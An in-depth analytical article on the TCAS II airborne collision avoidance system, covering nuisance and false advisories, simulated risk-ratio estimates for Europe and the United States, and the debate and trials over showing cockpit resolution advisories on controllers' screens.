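A rising tau usually means that the aircraft will miss each other, so it is a useful reason to withhold an RA. But if one of them then turned towards the other, there would be no time to react. The designers therefore prevent tau from rising once the aircraft are within 1.7 nautical miles. As a result, two aircraft that converge while lining up with neighbouring runways could keep a low tau after their paths become parallel, and then receive RAs once their heights are close enough. ACAS Xo, the set of extra modes for such operations, can prevent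 unwanted RAs if the runways are at least 3,000 feet apart.

### When the response does harm

A crew that leaves its assigned altitude may lose separation from a third aircraft. EUROCONTROL accepts that this concern cannot be dismissed, but argues that avoiding the immediate collision takes precedence and that TCAS II can also respond to the new threat.

The risk depends greatly on how accurately the pilot responds. In Drozdowski's data, the RAs in an encounter lasted 25 seconds on average. If a climb order lasts that long, a pilot in level flight who responds after the standard five-second delay gains about 460 feet, just under half the distance to the next level. At twice the required rate of climb, the gain is nearly 850 feet. The order often weakens before the 25 seconds are up, but European crews frequently overshot when it did.

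It is harder to establish how often these manoeuvres create a second conflict. Drozdowski's breakdown has no category for such conflicts, and Olszta and Olson did not look for them. The high share of RAs that require little or no change of path suggests that secondary conflicts are much rarer than nuisance RAs, but it does not give a rate.

Injuries come mainly from abrupt control movements. The push that injured 100 people near Yaizu was the captain's own attempt to avoid a collision, made against the RA, but it shows how an excessive response to an RA could injure people in the cabin. The standard manoeuvre uses an acceleration of 0.25 g, so people starting a descent briefly feel about three-quarters of their normal weight. They rise from the floor only if the aircraft accelerates downwards at more than 1 g, four times the standard amount. A response at the standard acceleration would therefore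 prevent this kind of injury and still give the protection that the designers intended.

### False advisories

Wrong altitude reports can create a conflict where none exists. Suppose one airliner is at 33,000 feet and another is 1,000 feet above it, but the upper aircraft's transponder wrongly reports 32,900 feet. The lower aircraft's TCAS II would normally order a climb, towards the other aircraft's real position. The controller's screen would show the same wrong altitude. Small errors matter less, but Olszta and Olson suspected that altitude reports in 100-foot steps caused some unnecessary orders to climb or descend.

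Military pilots take precautions to avoid triggering RAs. In a standard formation, only the leader keeps a transponder on. A fighter pilot escorting an airliner can switch off the fighter's altitude reports, which limits the airliner's system to a TA. Otherwise, the airliner's crew might manoeuvre in response to an RA, and the fighter pilot could mistake this for a hostile act.

On 1 March 2025, a month after the Washington collision, several crews approaching the same airport received collision alerts. The FAA said at the time that there was no conflicting traffic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress reviews deadly DC midair collision*. The alerts affected at least a dozen flights, some of which abandoned their landings, according to Air Freight News' *Navy, Secret Service counter-drone technology testing led to faulty cockpit alerts*.

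Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing later that month that the Secret Service and the Navy had been improperly testing counter-drone equipment. He said the Navy had used the same radio band as TCAS despite an earlier FAA warning (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*). DroneXL (2025) reported that the FAA's acting administrator, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account.

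The Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the Washington region that day, according to AirlineGeeks' *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. In a letter of 14 April based partly on an FAA briefing, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) reported ten false RAs and three abandoned approaches during the first week of March. They wrote that the FAA had traced the interference to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment for certain frequencies and with filters, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits and without the required notice.

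The members also asked whether the Secret Service had been testing the equipment or responding to a possible drone. If it was responding to a drone, its denial of testing and the FAA's finding could both be correct. The members' letter does not explain how the interference produced signals that TCAS II interpreted as aircraft.

*Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) examines whether someone could cause such alerts on purpose. The researchers ran the standard ACAS X software on 6,000 recorded flight paths and added simulated false signals. These triggered an alert in 44 per cent of runs, and in 79 per cent at lower altitudes, with an average deviation of 590 feet. The percentages assume a capable attacker, so they do not measure how likely an attack is. An attacker could not steer an aircraft at will. In 2020 the researchers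 knew of no publicly reported attack on TCAS in service.

### Obeying an order that may be wrong

An exception for unneeded RAs would require pilots to recognise them within seconds. EUROCONTROL advises that nobody can do this reliably until the recordings are available. A successful level-off and the start of a level bust can look the same from the cockpit, and ignoring the RA is far more dangerous in the second case. Most nuisance RAs require little movement, so they are a weak reason to let pilots choose which RAs to follow, though they are a good reason to improve procedures and equipment.

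False RAs are a harder case because the argument for obedience depends on TCAS II having better information than the pilot, and a false altitude or signal removes that advantage. But a single crew usually cannot tell that the information is false, and a habit of doubting RAs would also affect how crews respond to real ones. Controllers are better placed to notice when several crews report alerts in the same place with no visible traffic. They can then warn other crews while the authorities find the source.

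Crews can also select TA-only mode, which stops all RAs, including those against aircraft unrelated to the nuisance they wanted to avoid. Some authorities allow this for closely spaced parallel approaches, but ICAO recommends keeping RAs on during parallel approaches because an aircraft could stray into the approach path. Other aircraft can still receive RAs against an aircraft in TA-only mode, but the two systems don't coordinate. If both crews have selected TA-only mode, neither receives an RA.

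False alerts could lead crews to select TA-only mode. Smith and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots who thought TCAS was malfunctioning tended to select this mode or switch the system to standby. Crews can also leave TCAS in TA-only mode by mistake. Michalski and Drozdowski found 414 aircraft in TA-only mode, and 291 of them were in it on only one day, which is consistent with a mistake. A few were in it on as many as ten days, which more likely indicates a technical fault.

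## How much the system reduces collision risk: simulated encounters and accident counts

Whether TCAS II's unneeded and harmful advisories are acceptable depends on how many collisions it prevents. This cannot be measured directly from accident records because collisions are too rare. Katz and colleagues put the present rate for jet transports at about one midair collision per 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so that is roughly one collision every nine years. If the true rate were twice as high, there would still be about a one in eight chance of no collision in nine years, so even a doubling of the risk could go unnoticed for a long time.

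Researchers estimate the benefit by simulation. The main studies find that TCAS II removes 97 to 98 per cent of the collision risk when both aircraft carry it and both crews respond correctly. The best-documented estimate for real conditions, in European airspace around 2002, was about 70 per cent. Much of the difference comes from aircraft that do not carry the system, and some from pilots who respond late, weakly or not at all.

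### Building the encounters

Recorded encounters are a poor test of a collision avoidance system because the aircraft rarely come close enough to collide. The British work in the late 1980s that seemed to contradict MITRE's results had this weakness. One remedy was to shift recorded tracks sideways until the aircraft met. MITRE instead developed an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft approach each other, and ICAO made this method its standard in 1997.

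Arino, Carpenter and colleagues built such a model for ACASA, a EUROCONTROL project, and describe it in *Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe* (2002). They searched about a million flight hours of British and French radar recordings for pairs of aircraft that might have received a resolution advisory (RA) and whose horizontal miss distance was so small that only chance had kept it from being zero. They collected 2,387 encounters, excluding unsuitable ones such as two military jets flying together. They counted how often each kind of encounter occurred, for example one aircraft climbing towards another in level flight, and turned the counts into probabilities. A computer can use those probabilities to generate any number of new encounters.

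Each simulated pair of aircraft flies its course twice, first without TCAS II and then with it. In the second run, the software receives the distances and altitude reports it would have had in flight. If it issues an RA, the program changes the aircraft's path according to an assumed pilot response. The researchers add typical altimeter errors and count the near midair collisions (NMACs) in both runs, meaning cases where the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, but counting them lets the program treat aircraft as points. Arino and colleagues also admit to a political reason, which is that people do not react emotionally to the abbreviation "NMAC".

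*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) used an American model of close encounters in which only about 3 of every 1,000 encounters led to a near collision without TCAS II. A simple simulation of 500,000 encounters would produce about 1,500 near collisions without the system and perhaps 24 with it, and 24 is too few to compare two versions of the software. The researchers therefore generated dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and gave each one less weight in the result.

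### The risk ratio

The standard measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near midair collision with the system / probability without it

A ratio of 100 per cent means that the system makes no difference, and a ratio of 10 per cent means that it removes nine-tenths of the risk. The ratio includes unresolved near collisions, which happen with or without the system, and induced ones, which happen only with it. For instance, an RA can induce a near collision by sending an aircraft towards another whose reported altitude is wrong.

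The following numbers are invented. They describe the same system in two regions, one of which has four times as many near collisions to begin with:

| | Riskier region | Safer region |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated encounters | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Near collisions without the system | 2,000 | 500 |
| Unresolved | 160 | 40 |
| Induced | 60 | 60 |
| Near collisions with the system | 220 | 100 |
| Risk ratio | 11% | 20% |

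The system fails to resolve 8 per cent of the original near collisions in each region. It also induces the same number in each, because the induced ones come from encounters that would otherwise have been safe. The safer region has fewer near collisions in total but a much worse ratio.

A risk ratio therefore depends on the airspace as well as the equipment. Arino and colleagues found that the assumed rate of near collisions without the system affected their results more than any other factor. They chose 3 per 10 million flight hours, but wrote that they could not guarantee the figure and would not wish to defend it.

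### Estimates before 2002

MITRE's 1983 and 1985 studies were the first comprehensive ones, and analysed every event that could lead to a collision with TCAS II on board. Arino and colleagues consider the results too optimistic, because real encounters were much more complex than anyone had expected. In 1993 ICAO's expert panel agreed on a risk ratio of 11 per cent in ideal circumstances, a compromise between results from several countries.

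Lincoln Laboratory used simulation more narrowly, to test version 6.04a, which the United States had required partly to correct a potential safety problem in earlier versions. The laboratory simulated about two million encounters between pairs of equipped aircraft, based on recorded tracks, to check that the correction worked and to find where the logic performed poorly (Drumm 1996).

Most of this work tested the logic alone and assumed that crews followed its advice. In 1995 Britain's air traffic service commissioned a study of the whole system, including pilots' behaviour. The study estimated that about a third of the original risk remained, even when it counted the benefit of TCAS II in helping pilots to see other traffic. That benefit was smaller than the loss from pilots who did not follow their RAs. The study covered only encounters in which one aircraft had the system.

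### ACASA's estimates for Europe

ACASA first tested the logic with ideal pilots and aircraft that reported their altitude in steps of 100 feet:

| Other aircraft | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without TCAS II | 9.2% | 13.7% | 22.9% |
| With TCAS II | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |

In both cases, the system itself had created more than half of the remaining risk. Reporting altitude in 25-foot steps improved the ratios to 19.2 and 2.8 per cent. The method is less precise than the decimals suggest. Two teams independently programmed the same model and got results that differed by about 50 per cent, so the published figures are estimates between the two.

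To cover the whole system, the researchers built an event tree, a diagram of 535 logical steps that combines the simulation results with the probabilities of other events. These include a pilot ignoring the RA, seeing the other aircraft in time or preferring a controller's instruction. With about 63 per cent of aircraft equipped, the risk of collision in European airspace was 29.9 per cent of what it would have been without the system. With 70 per cent equipped, as expected after the second stage of the European requirement, the figure was 24.2 per cent. Installing TCAS II on an aircraft reduced that aircraft's risk by a factor of more than three, regardless of how many others already had it.

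Many of the probabilities in the tree were judgements. Uncertainty about how often pilots respond promptly alone turned a ratio of 25 per cent into a range of 18 to 32 per cent.

In the tree, the ratio was 38.0 per cent if every pilot ignored RAs, because traffic advisories still prompted crews to look for the other aircraft or call the controller. It was 56.9 per cent if pilots followed RAs as usual but the advisories had no such effect. In this model, traffic advisories alone therefore prevent more collisions than RAs alone. This odd result deserves some scepticism because it depends on assumptions about how often a pilot who is looking for an aircraft finds it and avoids it. The Tupolev's crew over Überlingen and the 747's captain near Yaizu both saw the other aircraft and descended towards it.

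### When pilots do not respond as assumed

ACASA based two alternative pilots on recordings from the early 1990s, and simulated them with the equipment expected after the second stage of the European requirement:

| | Slow pilot | Standard pilot | Aggressive pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reaction time | 9 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Acceleration | 0.10 g | 0.25 g | 0.25 g |
| Rate of climb or descent | 500 ft/min | 1,500 ft/min | 3,700 ft/min |
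| Unresolved | 29.6% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| Induced | 33.7% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| Risk ratio | 63.3% | 9.0% | 6.3% |

The slow pilot loses most of the benefit. In the 30 seconds after an order to climb, a standard pilot in level flight gains about 590 feet and the slow pilot about 160. If the order was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, a climb of 160 feet may end at that altitude, which helps explain why induced near collisions rise so sharply.

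The aggressive pilot is slightly safer from the aircraft that caused the RA, but the average deviation grows from 189 to 453 feet. The share of RAs that move an aircraft more than 600 feet rises from 0.5 to 6.5 per cent, which increases the danger to other traffic.

The event tree gives less extreme results, because it also counts the benefit of the warnings and includes aircraft without TCAS II. These figures are for the first stage of the European requirement:

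| Pilot's behaviour | Risk in the airspace if all pilots do this | Risk to one pilot who does this while others behave typically |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores RAs | 38.0% | 45.8% |
| Always follows RAs, but slowly | 34.1% | 36.8% |
| Typical mixture | 29.9% | 27.8% |
| Never ignores an RA, but may follow the controller instead | 28.4% | 24.5% |
| Always follows the RA, with typical accuracy | 28.1% | 23.7% |
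| Always follows the RA accurately | 22.6% | 13.2% |

The middle column is relative to an airspace without the system, and the last column is relative to the risk to pilots of unequipped aircraft.

Giving the RA priority over the controller's instruction lowers a pilot's risk only from 24.5 to 23.7 per cent, while flying the RA accurately lowers it to 13.2 per cent. The priority rule still matters, because conflicts between the two can be fatal. But the difference suggests that slow and weak responses, which are far more common, reduce safety more overall.

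The table has no row for pilots who fly opposite to their RA, although the typical mixture includes a few. This should be worse than ignoring the RA, because the crew follows the other aircraft up or down and reduces the gap that aircraft could otherwise open, as in the head-on encounter worked out earlier.

EUROCONTROL's next study, *Final report on the safety of ACAS II* (Raynaud and Arino, 2006), replaced ACASA's data with recordings made after Europe halved the vertical separation at high cruising levels to 1,000 feet in January 2002. About two-thirds of the encounters at those levels involved aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart, and about a quarter involved aircraft crossing in altitude near their closest approach. Pilots were also responding better to RAs. Crews at four airlines responded to about 90 per cent of them, compared with 45 per cent of those requiring a change of path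 in the recordings ACASA had used. Their responses were generally close to the standard one, though a later and much larger sample of radar data still showed many weak responses.

### Version 7.1 and American traffic

Simulation can reveal a fault before it contributes to an accident. According to Espindle and colleagues, European analysts discovered the reversal fault through modelling in early 2000, about a year before the Yaizu near-collision and more than two years before Überlingen. Flight International reported that EUROCONTROL's researchers later identified eight other occurrences in Europe over five years. To help regulators decide how quickly to require the correction, EUROCONTROL's *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (2008) compared the collision risk under fifteen timetables, including a "late rush" in which most airlines waited until the last months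 before the deadline.

Espindle and colleagues then tested version 7.1 as a whole for the FAA. Their encounter model came from nine months of American radar data, covering 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. Its aircraft could turn or change vertical speed at any moment, while those in earlier models could manoeuvre only once. The researchers compared their results for the previous version, 7.0, with results from two older models:

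| Encounter model | Both crews respond | One of two equipped crews ignores its RA | Other aircraft has no TCAS II |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 2008 | 1.6% | 9.9% | 12.5% |
| European | 2.0% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| MITRE's older American model | 2.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% |

Katz and colleagues state that TCAS II reduces the risk by a factor of 8 when one aircraft is equipped and by a factor of 62 when both are. These factors appear to be the first row's results in another form, not separate evidence.

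With version 7.1, the figures in the first row become 1.59, 9.61 and 12.29 per cent. The improvement is small because the faults this version corrects matter in few encounters. But in encounters where one crew ignored its RA, version 7.1 prevented about 30 near collisions for each one it added.

If one crew ignores its RA, the ratio rises about sixfold, from 1.59 to 9.61 per cent. The induced part grows the most proportionally, from 0.31 to 4.27 per cent, because the crew that follows its RA may manoeuvre based on a prediction of the other aircraft's movement that proves wrong. If both crews ignore their RAs, the logic has no effect and the ratio is 100 per cent, apart from any benefit of the warnings.

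The European model gives worse results partly because its aircraft climb and descend more. Between 60 and 75 per cent of the aircraft in the American encounters were level, depending on altitude, compared with 35 to 55 per cent in the European ones. TCAS II has more difficulty predicting the path of an aircraft that is changing altitude. In the American model, the ratio for encounters with unequipped aircraft was 10.8 per cent if the other aircraft was level and 16.1 per cent if it was not.

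The American ratios may also look good because the model starts with too much risk. As the invented example shows, a high starting risk lowers the ratio without any improvement in the system. The model has one encounter per 61 flight hours, and without TCAS II about 3 in 1,000 encounters end in a near collision, or one every 20,000 hours. If a tenth of those were collisions, there would be one collision every 200,000 hours. Katz and colleagues give a rate of about one per 4 million hours for American general aviation, which covers private and other non-airline flying and mostly lacks such systems. ACASA's researchers had met the same problem and reduced the number of near collisions in their model to a rate they considered realistic.

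### The gains from ACAS Xa

ACAS Xa reportedly improves safety by 20 per cent over TCAS II and issues 65 per cent fewer alerts. "Safety" in such comparisons normally means the simulated probability of a near midair collision. If so, ACAS Xa would remove a fifth of the risk that remains with TCAS II. For example, if TCAS II reduced near collisions to 12.3 per cent of the number that would occur with no system, ACAS Xa would reduce them to about 9.8 per cent, preventing another 2 or 3 of every 100.

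The reduction in alerts is much larger, and it could improve safety in a way this calculation doesn't include. Simulated pilots respond the same way no matter how many unneeded alerts they have had, but real pilots might trust the system more if it interrupted them less often.

### What the simulations leave out

Nearly all of the simulated encounters involve two aircraft, so they don't test whether an RA creates a conflict with a third. ACASA estimated, from two events, that TCAS II has to handle several threats at once only about once in 170,000 flight hours. Espindle and colleagues recreated 28 recorded encounters near Boston in which version 7.1 would order "Level off" instead of a milder order. The new order triggered no RA against any of the 49 other aircraft in the surrounding airspace. This is reassuring, but the sample is small and covers only one change in one area.

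The choice of encounters may also favour the system, because the American researchers selected those that TCAS II "would be expected to safely resolve". Their model begins 1,000 feet above the ground, so it excludes low-altitude encounters like the one at Washington in 2025. Because many aircraft already carried TCAS II when the radar data were recorded, some of the tracks used to represent flight without the system may include responses to it.

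The simulations include ordinary altimeter errors, but ACASA did not have time to study faults in how altitude reports are encoded, which can make an aircraft appear far from its true height. Its event tree also omitted equipment failures and the effects of flying close to the ground.

Changes in human behaviour are harder to model. Arino and colleagues did not claim any benefit from pilots' general awareness of the traffic on their displays, partly because it might encourage pilots to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Controllers might likewise come to rely on TCAS II, despite ICAO's rule against doing so. Simulating the same encounters with and without the system cannot detect either change, because both would alter how often dangerous encounters arise.

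### The record since the mandates

Between 1970 and 2025 the collision rate for jet transports fell by a factor of nearly 100, while the hours flown grew eightfold. TCAS II can account for only part of this drop. If it reduces the risk to about a quarter, as ACASA estimated, other improvements such as better radar and procedures must have reduced it by a factor of about 25. Airlines also began flying TCAS II in full-time service only in 1990, twenty years into the period.

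The present collision rate provides a rough check on ACASA's estimate. The project assumed 3 collisions per 100 million flight hours without the system. Reducing this to 24.2 per cent gives one collision per 140 million hours, nearly five times the rate that Katz and colleagues report for jets worldwide. The gap suggests that ACASA either overestimated the risk without the system or underestimated the protection it gives, though the two figures cover different aircraft, regions and years and need not match. If ACASA overestimated the risk without the system, the true risk ratio would be worse than the published one.

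The collisions since the mandates are too few for a finer comparison, but they show that aircraft carrying the equipment can still collide. Both aircraft in the Überlingen collision had working TCAS II. The Washington collision of January 2025 was the first midair collision involving a jet transport anywhere in the world in nine years, and the airliner's system could give only a warning.

Encounters in which an RA was the last barrier are more numerous, and one involved Iberia and Air Europa aircraft over the Atlantic on 10 July 2026. Such cases show the system working as intended, but they cannot simply be counted as prevented collisions, because an analyst would have to work out where each aircraft would have gone without the RA, including whether a controller or pilot would have acted in time. Even if the aircraft would have had a near midair collision, ACASA's assumptions imply that they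 would have hit each other only about one time in ten.

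## Whether controllers should see cockpit advisories: trials, surveys and practice

Pilots can learn to refuse an order that contradicts a resolution advisory (RA), but it would be better if controllers never gave such an order. RA downlink automatically displays RAs on controllers' screens and is meant to be used so that they learn of an RA sooner than they would from a pilot's report. Several European centres use it, but the controllers' federation IFATCA opposes it, and aviation authorities disagree about whether it helps.

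### How late controllers learn of an RA

Pilots have to report any RA that takes them off their clearance, but they often do so late or not at all. According to 2009 figures in SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025), pilots reported only 48 per cent of RAs to climb or descend. They reported half of all RAs within 16 seconds, though this figure probably covers only the RAs that they reported at all. Some reports were long, incomplete or wrong, so the controller had to ask for clarification.

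The British research company QinetiQ modelled the whole delay for EUROCONTROL in 2005. It divided the delay into steps, such as the radar antenna's rotation and the controller's interpretation of the message, and drew a random duration for each. According to EUROCONTROL's *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study)* (2007), an en-route controller who relied on the pilot's report learned of an RA an average of 30 seconds after it began. In European radar data, the RAs in an encounter lasted an average of 25 seconds, so many controllers would learn of an RA only after it had ended.

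Even an instant display could not prevent every contrary order, because at Überlingen and Yaizu the controller spoke before the RA. But a fast display might have stopped the Zurich controller from repeating his order seven seconds after the RA, and the Geneva controller from giving the contrary order near Bern nine seconds after the RA. A ten-second delay would have been too long in both cases.

### How the RA reaches the ground

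In EUROCONTROL's *FARADS* technical study, the consultancy Helios Technologies compared four routes in detail:

- **Mode S radar report.** The transponder sends details of the RA in reply to an interrogation from a Mode S radar.
- **Extended squitter.** The aircraft broadcasts the RA on 1090 MHz, in the kind of message that ADS-B uses, and ground receivers pick it up.
- **RA broadcast.** TCAS II sends out a separate message about the RA, which ground stations can receive.
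- **Coordination messages.** Ground receivers listen to the exchange between two aircraft's systems.

Helios preferred Mode S wherever radar coverage existed, and thought extended squitter could be used elsewhere. It concluded that a dedicated network of receivers would not justify its cost. The Mode S standard already includes the RA report, so the radars need little change, but the software behind the controllers' screens needs more.

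A rotating radar can collect the report only when its antenna next points at the aircraft. QinetiQ estimated that with Mode S the controller would be aware of the RA within 9 seconds in 95 per cent of cases. EUROCONTROL specialists interviewed for *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* (2017), a study by Belgium's air traffic control provider, Belgocontrol, thought the information had to arrive in less than eight seconds to be useful. Mode S is therefore fast enough in many cases, but with little margin. An ADS-B broadcast does not wait for an antenna to turn, so it should be faster where there are receivers.

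The Czech provider reports a display delay of under two seconds. A radar antenna normally takes longer than that to make a full turn, so the figure may exclude the wait for the next sweep, or the system may combine several radars.

The same specialists had never found an error in the type of RA transmitted. Faulty aircraft equipment sends empty messages, which can make up to 95 per cent of the total, but software can filter them out before they reach the screen.

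### Trials with controllers

Danish investigators suggested giving controllers RA information in 2001, after an incident at Copenhagen. EUROCONTROL launched its feasibility study, FARADS, in 2003. In the first trial, in November 2003, 30 controllers from ten European centres watched replays of traffic on four versions of the screen, one of which showed no RAs. *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (Dehn, 2009) found that displaying RAs helped controllers know which RAs the aircraft had received. It did not significantly improve their understanding of the conflict or of what would happen next, and eye-tracking showed no significant difference in where they looked. Because the controllers could only watch, the trial could not show whether displaying RAs would change what they told pilots.

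The second trial, in late 2005, let controllers direct the traffic. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) describes how 12 controllers from four centres worked in pairs, one speaking to the pilots and the other coordinating with neighbouring sectors. Specialists playing the pilots tried to produce one RA in each run, either by climbing or descending fast towards an assigned level or through a pilot's or controller's mistake. They reported the RA either at once or after the danger had passed. Controllers had the display in 24 of the 48 successful runs.

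Controllers gave two instructions to aircraft that were responding to an RA. Both contradicted the RA, and both came in runs without the display. In each case the controller was trying to keep the aircraft away from a third one. Two cases are too few to show that the display prevents such instructions, which is the result supporters of RA downlink most need. Even if the display had no effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance of both instructions coming in runs without it.

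One of the two controllers gave the contrary order after receiving the pilot's report, so prompt information was not enough on its own, though a display might have served as a continuing reminder. EUROCONTROL also points out that the participants had just been reminded of the rules, so controllers at work might make this mistake more often.

The other measures gave a mixed picture:

| Measure | Without the display | With the display |
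|---|---|---|
| Contrary instructions | 2 | 0 |
| Runs in which controllers gave traffic information | 12 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Runs with a loss of separation after the RA | 8 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Memory of RAs caused by an error | Worse | Better |
| Memory of RAs caused by a fast level-off | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Controllers' own ratings of workload | No significant difference | No significant difference |

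The memory test covered details such as the aircraft involved, their assigned levels and the direction of the RA. The display helped only when the RA resulted from a mistake, which is also when a controller is most likely to have misunderstood the situation.

The fall in traffic information is harder to interpret. EUROCONTROL had planned to count such information as a sign of good performance, but later argued that it could distract a busy crew or mislead them if it was wrong. Researchers should be cautious about reinterpreting a measure after an experiment has begun. But the argument has some merit, because at Überlingen the controller misinformed the Tupolev's crew about which side the Boeing was on.

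All the losses of separation involved at least one aircraft from the original encounter, and they were equally common with and without the display. The trial gave no evidence that earlier notice helped controllers prevent such follow-up conflicts, as supporters had hoped it would.

Opponents had feared that controllers would concentrate on the RA and neglect other aircraft. As a test, the simulated pilots made unrelated requests after the encounter. Controllers answered 67 of the 80 recorded requests correctly and promptly, and the display made no clear difference. The requests may have been too easy to reveal a small effect. After RAs caused by errors, controllers with the display handed more aircraft to the next sector late, but this difference was not statistically significant.

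In EUROCONTROL's report on the trial, the researchers found no evidence that controllers neglected other aircraft. But in its final report on the whole project, EUROCONTROL warned that better understanding of the RA might have come at the expense of lower-priority aircraft. The late handovers make the warning reasonable, but they do not prove that this happened.

A further trial with four controllers examined traffic near airports, where aircraft have to come extremely close before TCAS II issues an RA. Errors caused more of the RAs in the runs with the display than in those without it, and RAs caused by errors are harder to handle. EUROCONTROL concluded that this biased the comparison against the display and left the results out of its overall assessment.

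SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* reports that simulations at Langen, Germany, in 2014 confirmed that the display was feasible. They did not show which procedure was best or how much the display contributed to safety, because the simulator could not reproduce authentic RAs. The 2005 trial is therefore still the most informative of these experiments, although its participants encountered an RA in every successful run and controllers rarely encounter one at work.

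### What the controllers thought

Most controllers in both trials saw advantages in the display. In the second trial, their average ratings were 3.6 out of 5 for its usefulness and 4.1 for its help in avoiding instructions to an aircraft with an RA. They also gave 4.1 for its help in providing traffic information, although they had provided less traffic information when using the display. This mismatch is a reason to treat the other ratings more as opinions about the idea than as measurements of the display's effect.

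Ratings after individual runs were more divided. When asked whether the display had improved their understanding, controllers gave one of the two lowest scores 19 times and one of the two highest 22 times. They seldom felt distracted, but the RA information confused seven of the 12 at least once. Some complained of overlapping aircraft labels. Others misread the horizontal bar for "Adjust vertical speed" as level flight, much as pilots misread the same order.

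Controllers agreed most strongly that pilots should still report RAs by radio, which scored 4.3. They disagreed about when their responsibility for separation should end. Three of the six pairs wanted it to end only with the pilot's report, and the other three thought the display should be enough.

### The case for the display

In recommendation 08/2004, the BFU asked ICAO to start developing RA downlink through Mode S and ADS-B. The international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA) had already called, in *ACAS Improvements* (2003), for measures that would let controllers see an aircraft's current RA status.

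The best argument for the display is that it does not rely on a busy crew to report an RA over a radio frequency that may be occupied. At Überlingen, the controller missed the Boeing crew's report, and the Tupolev's crew made none. A display would have shown both RAs. In the remaining seconds, the controller could have avoided issuing climb or descent instructions, ordered a turn if there was time, and kept other traffic away.

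EUROCONTROL also commissioned a safety assessment from HVR Consulting, which identified a net benefit if the system met certain requirements. The assessment relied on the judgement of pilots, controllers and other specialists rather than operational data, so it could not quantify the benefit.

Preventing contrary orders may reduce risk only slightly. In ACASA's model, a pilot who always followed the RA had about 3 per cent less risk than one who sometimes followed the controller, and a display that prevented every contrary order would presumably achieve about the same reduction. This rough calculation leaves out any benefit from better handling of other traffic.

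### The objections

IFATCA's main objection is that a display gives controllers less information than a pilot's report. When a crew says "TCAS RA", the controller learns that there is an RA, that the crew is following it and that it is taking the aircraft off its clearance. The federation argues that an automatic message confirms none of these.

The first part of this objection is overstated, given how reliable EUROCONTROL's specialists found the messages. The second part is much stronger, because European radar data show that pilots did not respond to nearly a quarter of orders to climb or descend. If controllers stopped giving instructions whenever an RA appeared, some aircraft would have neither a pilot following the RA nor a controller trying to prevent a collision.

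The third part matters because many RAs don't require a change of path, or only require the pilot to level off where the controller intended. Belgian authorities classified 104 of the 124 TCAS reports from their airspace in 2015 as unnecessary, meaning that the controller's instructions were correct and would have kept the aircraft apart. A display would show these RAs alongside the dangerous ones, and controllers might start paying less attention to both.

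Displaying RAs to controllers also creates a legal problem, because under ICAO's rules the appearance of an RA on the screen does not end the controller's responsibility for separating the aircraft. Some participants in the 2005 trial feared that they would be blamed if they saw a pilot failing to follow an RA and said nothing. Yet if they intervened, they could distract the crew or repeat an RA that had since been reversed. HindSight (2008), EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, describes the start of an RA as a drastic change in responsibility. One pair of controllers in the trial made a related point about training, since an RA, unlike most warnings, requires the controller to hold back.

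In *TCAS RA Display to Controllers*, a 2015 legal assessment, lawyers for EUROCONTROL and DFS (Germany's air traffic control provider) argued that "responsible" has a legal meaning here as well as an operational one. According to Belgocontrol's summary, they suggested new wording under which a controller "informed of an RA" by any means would no longer be responsible for that aircraft and would stop trying to change its path.

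Belgocontrol rejects this solution. Many centres have no display, so a pilot who heard nothing would not know whether the controller had deliberately stopped giving instructions. The new rule would also stop controllers from instructing flights whose RAs require no deviation. Belgocontrol's position seems the better one as long as so many pilots fail to respond to RAs. But if the present rule stays, a provider with a display could face questions in court about how its controllers used it, and a provider without one about why it withheld available information.

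The display can also lag, so when an RA reverses, which can happen within seconds, the screen may still show the old direction. SKYbrary notes that all surveillance information has this limitation, but an outdated arrow could be particularly misleading if a controller chose a climb or descent to match it. It is safer for controllers to treat the display as a reason to give no vertical instruction.

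IFATCA has not ruled out accepting the display if it becomes compulsory. *Why TCAS Downlinking Is a Bad Idea* lists the federation's conditions, including clear legal responsibilities, transmission without delay, compatibility with ground-based alarms and very few nuisance or false alerts. Existing Mode S systems cannot meet the condition on delay if it is taken literally.

### Where controllers have it

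There are three possible policies. A centre can leave RAs off the screen, show them for information only, or require controllers to treat them like a pilot's report. The centres whose procedures Belgocontrol describes chose the second. Its survey shows how practice stood in 2017:

| Country or centre | Position |
|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Displayed for information only; controllers learn not to contradict the RA |
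| Hungary | Displayed for information only; controllers remain responsible until the pilot reports |
| Luxembourg | Displayed since 2009 |
| Belgium | Displayed; the study recommends keeping it for information only, without its audible alert |
| Germany | Under consideration |
| Maastricht, EUROCONTROL's own control centre | No plans |
| United Kingdom | Prohibited |
| France and the United States | Decided against it |

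Hungarian controllers must officially disregard the display when they issue a clearance, so they could still lawfully contradict an RA they can see. In practice, they usually wait for the pilot to confirm the RA, so any protection against contrary orders comes from this habit rather than the written procedure. The Hungarian provider's safety unit had received only a few comments about problems. The Czech provider's approach is more consistent, because its controllers remain responsible for separation but train specifically to avoid contradicting the RA. Neither provider's account gives the number of contrary orders before and after the display was introduced, which would be the most direct evidence of its value.

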